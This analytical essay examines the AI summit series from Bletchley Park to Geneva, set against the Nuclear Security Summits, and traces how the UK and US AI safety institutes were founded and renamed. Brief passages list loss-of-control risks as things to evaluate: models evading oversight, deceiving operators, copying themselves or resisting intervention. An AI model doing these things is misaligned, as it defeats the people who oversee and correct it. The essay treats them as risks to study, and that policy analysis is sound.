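The Bletchley Declaration opens with the benefits of AI, and its signatories agreed that fairness, bias and privacy needed attention. They singled out frontier models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies in response. Both the United States and China signed the declaration. Lucia Velasco points out in *The AI Summit Series*, written for the British research organisation GovAI, that it was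 the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI.

At the Bletchley Park roundtable on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, participants thought that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future systems. They raised the possibility of restricting, or even pausing, parts of frontier development. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some participants suggested that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually have to become legally binding. Everyone agreed to return to these ideas in Korea and France, but neither summit's declaration adopted them.

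The participants also held "a range of views" on which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. At the summit, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for responsible AI in Africa.

The firmest results came from smaller groups. All the countries present supported a scientific report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Only some of them, without China, agreed with the companies that governments should test new models before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summit series as running on twin tracks, a larger one that included China and a smaller one of US allies. This complicates any claim that the narrow agenda produced these results, since both tracks had the same agenda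 and more happened on the one with fewer and friendlier members.

Six months later in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that gave equal weight to safety, innovation and inclusivity. The next day, 27 countries backed a ministerial statement. China signed neither, though according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, it had not ruled out taking part in future, and it did sign in Paris. The study describes the voluntary safety commitments by leading AI developers as Seoul's most significant result. The companies promised to publish frameworks for keeping the risks of their frontier systems tolerable.

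Ministers in Seoul also promised to work on thresholds beyond which AI risks would be too severe to accept. They named two dangers in particular, models that help someone build biological or chemical weapons and models that evade human oversight. They planned to bring proposals to Paris, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

### Paris: money, and two missing signatures

France invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, and added science days, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events around the two official days. Work on frontier risks remained part of the track on trust.

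An early version of the Paris summit's statement leaked on the first morning. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, called this draft vague, with no firm commitments and only a cursory allusion to the aims of Bletchley Park. It also cites a report in the *Times* that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet did not mention existential risk but did mention the environment and the UN. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China and India.

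The United States did not sign the third summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Atlantic Council, 2025). Britain did not sign either, for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with hard questions of national security. Britain had chosen roughly that subject when it hosted the first summit in 2023.

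The Paris summit did better at raising money. Anne Bouverot, who ran it for President Macron, had earlier co-chaired a national commission that proposed a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in poorer countries, and a World AI Organisation. The fund largely came into being as Current AI, a foundation that started with $400 million from governments, philanthropies and companies and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. One of its flagship projects, according to OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*, is an initiative on open and trustworthy datasets. The summit did not produce the World AI Organisation, the only one of the three proposals that would have set binding standards.

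These sums were small compared with the investment pledges. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Both were mainly for building computing capacity.

Current AI is the best candidate for a counterexample to the expectation that broad summits would not found lasting bodies for concerns other than misuse and loss of control. It has money, and its purpose has little to do with either. But it supplies open data and tools, and has no power over an employer who uses a biased hiring system. It exists to spread the benefits of AI, which overlaps only partly with addressing the societal harms that the first summit left to other forums.

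### New Delhi: almost everybody signed

India's summit had the largest programme by far. Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, counted 793 public events, and the organisers recorded 600,000 participants. The number of countries and organisations endorsing the New Delhi Declaration rose from 88 to 91 within days of the meeting, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration.

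The text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted does not mention frontier AI, misuse or loss of control. It also does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", although one of the seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI". That group's subject appears under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the signatories agree that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects".

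Bias, discrimination, misinformation and human rights are missing as well. Jobs appear only in terms of skills and retraining. India broadened the agenda from danger to opportunity, but mostly left out the societal harms that Bletchley Park had left to others, along with the frontier risks.

The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its signatories "take note of" most of the summit's products, including a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy, and a network of scientific institutions. The government's list of results, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, also includes documents on child safety and climate that are not in the declaration. Taking note of a voluntary charter commits a government to nothing, and *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research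 lab on digital threats, found no means of enforcement in what the summit produced. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) views the same texts more favorably, as a framework that combines cooperation with respect for national sovereignty.

The companies made the most specific promises. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory*, participating firms pledged to publish anonymised data on how people use AI by the next summit, and to improve tests of their systems in different languages and cultures. They expect to report progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process. The data pledge gives New Delhi at least one output with a deadline, June 2027.

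Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". That description could also apply to Paris, and it nearly fits Bletchley Park, which also produced no binding commitments.

### The case for a narrow agenda

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco argued for a focused agenda on the grounds that leaders' attention is scarce. Heads of government and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the UN's AI for Good meeting to attend. They cannot go to everything, so they will skip a summit that offers nothing distinct. Those who do come cannot work seriously on five subjects in two days, so they treat all five superficially or neglect some. If every host chooses a new list of subjects, nobody builds on the last summit's work or tracks the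 old pledges as they accumulate.

She concluded that the series should concentrate on advanced AI, because no other major forum did so. She also concluded that it should keep including companies and civil society groups and tie its agenda to the work of the AI safety institutes. Her best evidence is the Seoul company commitments, which a meeting of governments alone, like the G20, could hardly have produced.

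Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, after a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. They compare three possible scopes: the dangers of advanced AI, as at Bletchley Park; its dangers and opportunities, as in Seoul; and advanced AI together with wider issues, as in Paris. They credit the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, partly to its clear scope. They worry that if the widest scope includes misinformation in general, every large technology company will have a stake and the summit will be drawn into old disputes about regulating social media.

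One proposal is to run the summits on two tracks, in recognition that a narrow scope puts people off. A core group of countries and leading AI companies would deal with advanced AI. A larger group, with an agenda set by the host, would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Three consecutive hosts would plan together, and a small permanent team would keep the records.

Critics of New Delhi's programme made a similar point about dilution. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) quotes Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, as saying that a good consultant faced with seven themes would recommend pushing one, "maybe two". Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, saw no problem with an agenda he called "quite wide and comprehensive". He added that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion but that the conversation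 had moved on since 2023, because "the worst has not come true".

Singh's remark is a weak argument for dropping the subject, since people have to prepare for a rare disaster before it happens. But India's loss of focus was deliberate, and the remark gives some indication of what hosts want.

### The price of a narrow agenda

The objection to a narrow focus is that it determines which countries have influence. If a summit concentrates on models that only American and Chinese companies can build, most of the countries attending have little say. Speaking to Transformer, Velasco asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country at the other end of AI development. She may well be right that superpowers have little incentive to do so, but the other countries will also live with whatever the superpowers decide, and they have their own priorities, starting with access to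 the technology.

Some people who work on safety accept part of this criticism. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the field's failure to include the Global South in the conversation was a flaw. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed. At the New Delhi summit, she launched a research network on AI safety in the Global South.

The two-track proposal only partly answers the objection. The memo suggests admitting countries to the core group based on criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent and jurisdiction over leading developers. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all signed the Bletchley Declaration, would probably not qualify. The proposal is narrower in membership than the first summit, which restricted the subject but let poorer countries discuss it. In the larger track, these countries could discuss the benefits of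 AI but perhaps not whether a system could escape control.

Civil society groups have a different complaint, which broadening the agenda did little to resolve. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argue in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that societal impact was never really central at any of the summits. They credit India with being the first host to open the event beyond invited guests. Yet civil society organisations were missing from the main discussions on the day the technology chief executives attended, and the organisers put the only all-women panel, on which some of the critics spoke, in a distant room at the end of the last day. The dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

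Gupta, who directs the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, found that government bodies were involved in organising about 40% of the events, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Terms like "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" rarely appeared in the titles of the high-level sessions. Gupta calls his keyword count rough, and he published it the day before the summit opened, so it doesn't cover what was discussed there. The count is consistent with the text of the declaration.

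In *Reframing Impact*, AI Now Institute asks whether civil society should engage with the summits at all, when the most important fights are national or, for data centres, local. In *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*, Partnership on AI calls for civil society to have a seat where officials negotiate and draft the outcomes, and not only on panels. That demand has little to do with the breadth of the agenda, since a summit on loss of control alone could meet it and the India summit did not, despite covering seven themes.

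### How far the comparison supports either side

A narrow agenda does not seem to win more signatures. The summit whose declaration left out frontier risks got 91 endorsements and reunited the United States, Britain and China. Theories of friction would predict roughly this, because governments agree most easily when they don't have to commit to anything. Velasco's argument is more fairly read as a claim about what governments agree to.

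Leaders have also kept attending, contrary to her prediction that they would stop making time for a summit without a distinct purpose. Heads of state and the chief executives of the largest AI companies came to New Delhi, where a trade fair attended by a prime minister was apparently reason enough to travel. Two more governments have already signed up as hosts.

The summits with narrower agendas have the better record on results. Bletchley Park and Seoul led to a scientific report, a testing plan and company commitments, and people can check whether each of them happened. Paris and New Delhi led to one foundation, one dated company pledge and many documents. But Seoul already had three themes, and it produced the most specific company commitments of the series. Some breadth was evidently compatible with results, as long as safety remained a separate theme.

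The change of US administration is the hardest factor to separate from the agenda. Both productive summits took place under President Biden, and both broad ones under President Trump. Even if France had kept to the Bletchley Park agenda in February 2025, Vance would still have come to Paris with a speech against "hand-wringing about safety", and it is difficult to imagine him signing a text about catastrophic harm. The reported American conditions included one subject from the narrow agenda, existential risk, and two from the broad one, the environment and the UN. The broad agenda gave the United States more to object to, but it would still have objected to a narrow one.

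The same American administration was in office for the Paris and New Delhi summits, which makes them useful to compare. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention existential risk or the UN, and the closest it comes to the environment is a passage on energy and natural resources. Whether or not by design, it meets all three conditions that the United States had reportedly set a year earlier, and this time the United States signed.

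The hosts differed as well. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the first summits benefited from hosts with expertise in advanced AI safety, which later hosts might lack. A government's priorities may also explain both its agenda and the results. A government that cares little about loss of control will choose a broad agenda and will not push for commitments on that risk, even if breadth itself does no damage. The record supports at most the claim that a narrow agenda helps governments get something done when they already want to act.

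The summits' results weaken the legitimacy argument about as much. Many more of the poorer countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration than the Bletchley one, which is a real gain, but the New Delhi declaration contains no protection against the harms AI might cause their citizens.

### The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016

The Nuclear Security Summits, an older series of leaders' meetings, are a better guide to what a narrow agenda can do because they have ended. In April 2009 President Obama called for the world to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later he hosted the first summit in Washington, with 47 countries. Three more followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

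The nuclear security summits were about nuclear terrorism, and in practice they focused on keeping highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium away from people who might make a bomb. They avoided disarmament and the disputes that regularly paralyse meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This allowed India, Pakistan and Israel, none of which belongs to the treaty, to take part.

The communiqués were non-binding and rather general, and progress came mainly through national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". Each leader was expected to announce something, such as giving up a stock of uranium, converting a research reactor to safer fuel, or ratifying a treaty. From 2012, groups of countries also brought joint pledges, or "gift baskets". No pledge needed anyone else's consent, so one reluctant government could not weaken the rest. The next summit, usually two years away, gave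 governments a deadline and an audience.

In a March 2016 fact sheet, the White House counted about 260 national commitments from the first three nuclear security summits and said that countries had carried out nearly three quarters of them. Ukraine sent the last of its highly enriched uranium to Russia in 2012, and more than a dozen countries gave up their stocks entirely during the Obama years. An important amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, which had been waiting for ratifications since 2005, took effect in May 2016. Governments chose their own targets and would have done some of these things anyway, but tonnes of weapons-usable material did leave places where thieves might have reached it.

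The four nuclear security summits, held over six years, hardly touched military stocks, which make up more than four fifths of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material. The communiqués only included a reminder that each state is responsible for securing all of its material, including what is in weapons. The exclusion was arguably necessary to get the nuclear powers to attend, because they would not have discussed their arsenals in such company, but it kept most of the dangerous material outside the process. This is the nearest precedent for the worry that subjects left off Bletchley Park's agenda will stay off the agendas of later summits.

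Russia refused to attend in 2016, and the series ended as planned near the end of Obama's presidency. The participants handed their unfinished work to five existing bodies and initiatives, including the UN, Interpol and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and set up a contact group of officials. The IAEA has held ministerial conferences on nuclear security since then. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, co-led by the United States and Russia, stopped its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that has ranked countries on nuclear security since 2012, reported that conditions were getting worse for the first time.

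The nuclear summits' physical achievements have lasted, since uranium that has left a country does not come back by itself. The political pressure faded once leaders stopped meeting, and the most durable venue was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. The AI summits have neither advantage, because nobody can ship a dangerous capability out of a country and there was no permanent international agency with a comparable mandate to take over. Velasco and colleagues' proposal for a semi-permanent secretariat therefore looks sensible. The nuclear summits' pledging format might also work for AI, since the company commitments made in Seoul already resembled a gift basket, with a deadline at the Paris summit.

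### Where frontier risks went

When the summits broadened, diplomacy on frontier risks continued in other, mostly smaller forums. The AI safety institutes carried on the technical work through their network. In June 2026 the G7 brought the heads of frontier AI companies into the leaders' talks in Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A few weeks later the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first report from its scientific panel.

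The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, have also begun bilateral talks on AI. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its own account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks included this.

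The United States and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither led to a standing process. The new dialogue will count as an institution only if it keeps meeting, and a channel for incidents will be most useful if both sides use it even when an incident embarrasses them.

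The dialogue's subject is close to what the British government put first in 2023, but it would be a stretch to credit Bletchley Park. Models have become much more capable since then, and both governments have had plenty of other reasons to worry. The dialogue excludes every other country, and it fits Velasco's remark about incentives, since superpowers will discuss such matters with each other and with few others.

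Switzerland now has to decide how much of this to bring back into the summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says its framework of prosperity and trust can adjust as the field changes quickly. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the main event will cost around CHF 6 million, and sponsors will have no influence over the agenda. Consultations with governments, companies, researchers and civil society will come first. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports on a workshop where groups from five regions discussed how to fund wider participation and hold signatories to their commitments.

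Swissinfo reported that when Switzerland announced it would host, its president said the country would work with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. That is a modest step towards the joint planning that the Oxford Martin memo recommended. Overall, though, little had changed by July 2026, when Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that hosts still set the agenda, with a makeshift secretariat, and repeated their call for two tracks.

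Some Swiss politicians want a more ambitious agenda than their government has announced. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, argues that Geneva should lay an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure could bring down others. He also wants common standards and independent testing, since developers still largely check their own models. Members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion that asks for this level of ambition and enough money to achieve it, and the Federal Council, after some hesitation, has recommended that parliament accept it.

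## How the AI safety institutes were founded and how their mandates changed

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, but had been building it under other names since the spring. In April the prime minister and the technology secretary announced the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), it became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, when it published its first progress report. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and kept the post through both changes of name.

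The taskforce had three jobs: researching the safety of advanced models, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The institute kept only the safety research. The other two jobs stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so one small team no longer had to both test and promote the technology.

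The September renaming came in the same month as the summit's objectives and scope document, which also used the term "frontier AI". The institute itself was a British decision. Sunak announced it on 26 October, six days before the delegates arrived, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee.

### Permanence and access to models

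The summit's most plausible contribution at home was to make a temporary taskforce permanent. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute as "established for the long-term". Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. They might have done this without a summit, since the taskforce was already hiring well and the prime minister liked it. But a host needs something to announce, and officials must have it ready by the summit.

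Access to companies' models is weaker evidence of the summit's influence, because Sunak had already announced that the leading companies would give the taskforce priority access to their systems. In the institute's founding text, the government says only that it "will seek" the same access for the institute. The summit at Bletchley Park added a joint agreement between several governments and the companies on testing models before release, which made it slightly more embarrassing for a company to refuse.

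The agreement was voluntary, and companies did not always act on it. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Access later improved, and in April 2026 a minister told parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models from leading companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's growing reputation for useful testing probably did more to improve access than anything the companies signed in 2023.

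### A founding mandate wider than the summit's list

The institute's mandate only partly followed the summit's agenda, which would have had the institute start with misuse and loss of control. DSIT's definition of AI safety is nearly the same as the one in the summit's scope document, except that officials added "understanding" to the prevention and mitigation of harms, and "social" to the kinds of harm. They also adopted the summit's choice of AI systems, as DSIT noted.

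They did not take over the ranking of risks. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and its early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber crime, biological or chemical science, weapons and large disinformation campaigns.
- Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and trust in institutions.
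- System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards withstand people who try to break them.
- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

Ministers advertised this breadth in the UK government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promising to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The scope document had assigned three societal harms to other forums: misinformation, bias and mass automation. Within six weeks, misinformation and bias were back in the institute's mandate, but mass automation was not. Labour markets appear in the minister's foreword but in none of the four areas.

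This broad mandate committed the government to little, because the institute had few powers. Its staff could evaluate models, do research and share information, so a biased model would at most lead to a critical report. DSIT stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

### Copies abroad and the network of institutes

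The summit's influence is easiest to see in other countries, though it is less clear in the United States. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, so the American plan cannot have been a response to anything delegates said at Bletchley Park. On 2 November, Britain announced partnerships with Singapore and with the American institute, which was still little more than a plan.

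The other institutes came later, and their timing followed the summits more closely. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and Singapore named one in May. Canada launched one that November, as did South Korea, which had promised its institute at the summit it hosted. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, shortly before they co-chaired the Paris summit. This sequence is difficult to explain without the summits, since several of these countries had no frontier AI company and no domestic campaign for a testing body.

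At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count organisations similar to Britain's institute in ten other countries, often set up with British help. The number depends on what counts as an institute, since Kenya joined the network before it had a dedicated one, and the EU's member is its AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law. China did not join, and in February 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions presented their own association as the country's counterpart.

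The British institute also helped by publishing Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, as open source. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use it, including the American one. A shared tool makes test results easier to compare. It also means that the easiest things for everyone else to test are those the British institute knows how to test.

Other governments set up similar institutes but kept less closely to the same list of risks. Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024 that covers fairness and inclusion, misinformation and privacy as well as security and high-risk uses. India organised its institute as a hub for universities, whose first projects included tools to reduce bias and audit algorithms. In San Francisco, the network chose to begin with testing general-purpose models, assessing risks, and addressing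 the risks of synthetic content such as deepfakes. Governments and foundations promised $11 million for research on synthetic content, which the hosts of the 2023 summit had mostly assigned to others.

This fits poorly with the earlier idea that the description of a problem determines what kind of institution follows. Governments adopted a laboratory designed for frontier models and then assigned it some societal harms as well. That does not show that the laboratories were good at the added work, since an institute can list fairness in a guide and still spend nearly all its time on cyber attacks.

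In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The British and American institutes, its best-resourced members, had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year, which gave the network an obvious reason to do the same. The members kept cooperating after the change, and "measurement" describes their joint work at least as well as "safety" did.

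### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that countries agreed to at Bletchley Park is the product that owes most to the summit itself. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing. Attending countries supplied members of an advisory panel, and the British institute housed the secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, which let governments with very different policies support it.

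The report was much broader than the agenda of the summit that commissioned it. The full edition of January 2025 sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunction covers unreliable products, bias and loss of control. Systemic risk covers jobs, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research.

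A literature review can easily cover many subjects. Adding a chapter on jobs takes a few economists and no security clearances, and no other chapter has to be removed. The panel also had members from about thirty governments with different concerns, so anyone who wanted to leave a subject out would have had to justify it.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 before the New Delhi summit, has a narrower scope. Bengio's team concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report still covers jobs and has a section on human autonomy, but bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer have their own sections. It therefore moved towards the original summit's priorities while the summits were moving away from them. The UN had by then set up its own scientific panel on AI with a wider remit, which gave the writers a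 good reason to specialise.

### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The announcement came on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse together with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

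In the same press release Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The table compares the institute's founding text with the announcement and with later descriptions from the institute and ministers. The last column draws on the AI Security Institute's current list of example research areas and a minister's answer of October 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

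| Subject | Founding text, November 2023 | Renaming, February 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Strength of safeguards | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Only in a later letter to MPs | Included, as alignment, control and autonomy |
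| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not mentioned by name | Included, with a new team | Included, as criminal misuse |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not mentioned | Included, as human influence |
| Privacy | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Job loss | Only in the foreword | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Kyle's claim describes the institute's work reasonably well. Its first published results on a set of leading models, in May 2024, covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and safeguards, but not bias. The institute did do a little work on bias. An early case study examined how a model's career advice changed with the class and sex of the person asking, much like the demonstration that staff had given at Bletchley Park. Hogarth, still the chair, said in the press release that the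 focus had been on security "from the start".

Kyle's claim is wrong as a description of the mandate, because the government had withdrawn a written promise. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made this objection in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, saying that the change risked leaving unaddressed a range of harms that the government had "previously committed to tackling" through the institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and doubted that there was still a plan for such harms anywhere else. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethical considerations.

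The AI Now Institute raised a separate objection, though people often group it with the one about bias. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), was concerned about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Frontier models have their own security weaknesses, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data that a defence ministry has trained them on. Khlaaf feared that a body close to both industry and the military would examine such systems superficially and then declare them ready. She welcomed signs that the UK institute might look into these risks, so her complaint was about the independence and depth of its tests rather than the omission of a topic.

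Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, to explain where the missing work would go. His department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social solutions to discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that systems do what their sellers claim. Neither replaces a team that can examine an unreleased model from the inside. Birtwistle's doubt has looked stronger since July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), which lists where the department's functions went, assigns online safety and misinformation to the culture ministry but does not mention algorithmic bias.

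Kyle's letter kept loss of control in the institute's mandate. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The letter is one of the few places where a product of the summit, in this case the report, visibly supports a choice about the institute's work. Alignment, control and autonomy are now three of the seven example research areas the institute lists, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and societal resilience.

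The new emphasis on crime does not fit well with a focus on frontier AI, because people can often make abusive images or run scams with ordinary models that anyone can download, and these crimes already have victims. The government added a present harm that no politician would defend and dropped one that had become politically contentious, so it was not sorting harms by whether they were present or future.

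### The American institute's three names

The American institute also began with a broad mandate. The Commerce Department directed it to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to look at both emerging risks and "known impacts". The department placed it in NIST, whose voluntary framework for managing AI risks already treated fairness as a property of trustworthy AI.

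President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, and the institute's director left the following month. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed the phrases "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's research partners and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to study "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. He did not mention loss of control. A month later the administration told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk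 framework.

Testing for bias returned in a different form. In September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Checking for political slant is a good use of a testing laboratory, but the evaluation also shows that CAISI had the skills to measure biased output and that an administration could direct those skills at the bias it cared about.

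In June 2026 the House of Representatives' science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a future cabinet secretary could close the centre, so legal status would matter more than another change of name.

By November 2026 the organisation had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described CAISSI as tiny, without a permanent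 leader and no longer publishing its research.

CAISI has survived a hostile change of government, which supports the expectation that institutions outlast the attention that created them. But an office that survives without publishing anything gives other governments, researchers and the public almost no help with frontier risks or societal harms, however useful its private advice may be to the White House.

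### What narrowed the mandates

The order of events suggests that the summit was not the main cause of the narrowing. The British and American governments both wrote broad mandates in November 2023, when the summit's narrow agenda was freshest. They narrowed those mandates in 2025, after elections had changed the party in power in both countries. Britain did so just after the Paris summit, which had covered jobs, culture and public services. Neither the narrow agenda of the first summit nor the broader one in Paris had a visible effect on the British institute's mandate.

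The wording also seems to reflect domestic and transatlantic politics. In February 2025 ministers excluded freedom of speech from the British institute's work, although its founding text had never mentioned the subject. The exclusion makes more sense in light of American politics. On the day of Kyle's announcement, at the same conference in Munich, Vice President Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free speech. Nobody has shown that the British government chose its words for an American audience, and it also wanted to present AI to voters as a source of growth. But that same week Britain, like the United States, had refused to sign the Paris statement, and its institute depended on models owned by American companies.

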